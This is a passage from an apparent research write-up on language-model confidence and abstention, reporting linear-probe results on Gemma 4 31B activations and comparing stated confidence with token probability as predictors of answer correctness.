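Activations in Gemma 4 31B show a similar difference. A linear probe on activations from just after the model answered, before it received the question about abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would abstain. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66.

All eight models still abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points depending on the model and dataset. Stated confidence can help a supervisor predict when a model will abstain, but it is less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

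Token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did for models without step-by-step reasoning. For reasoning models, stated confidence ranked answers better in four of the seven comparisons, possibly because these models have usually reached an answer before they write it.
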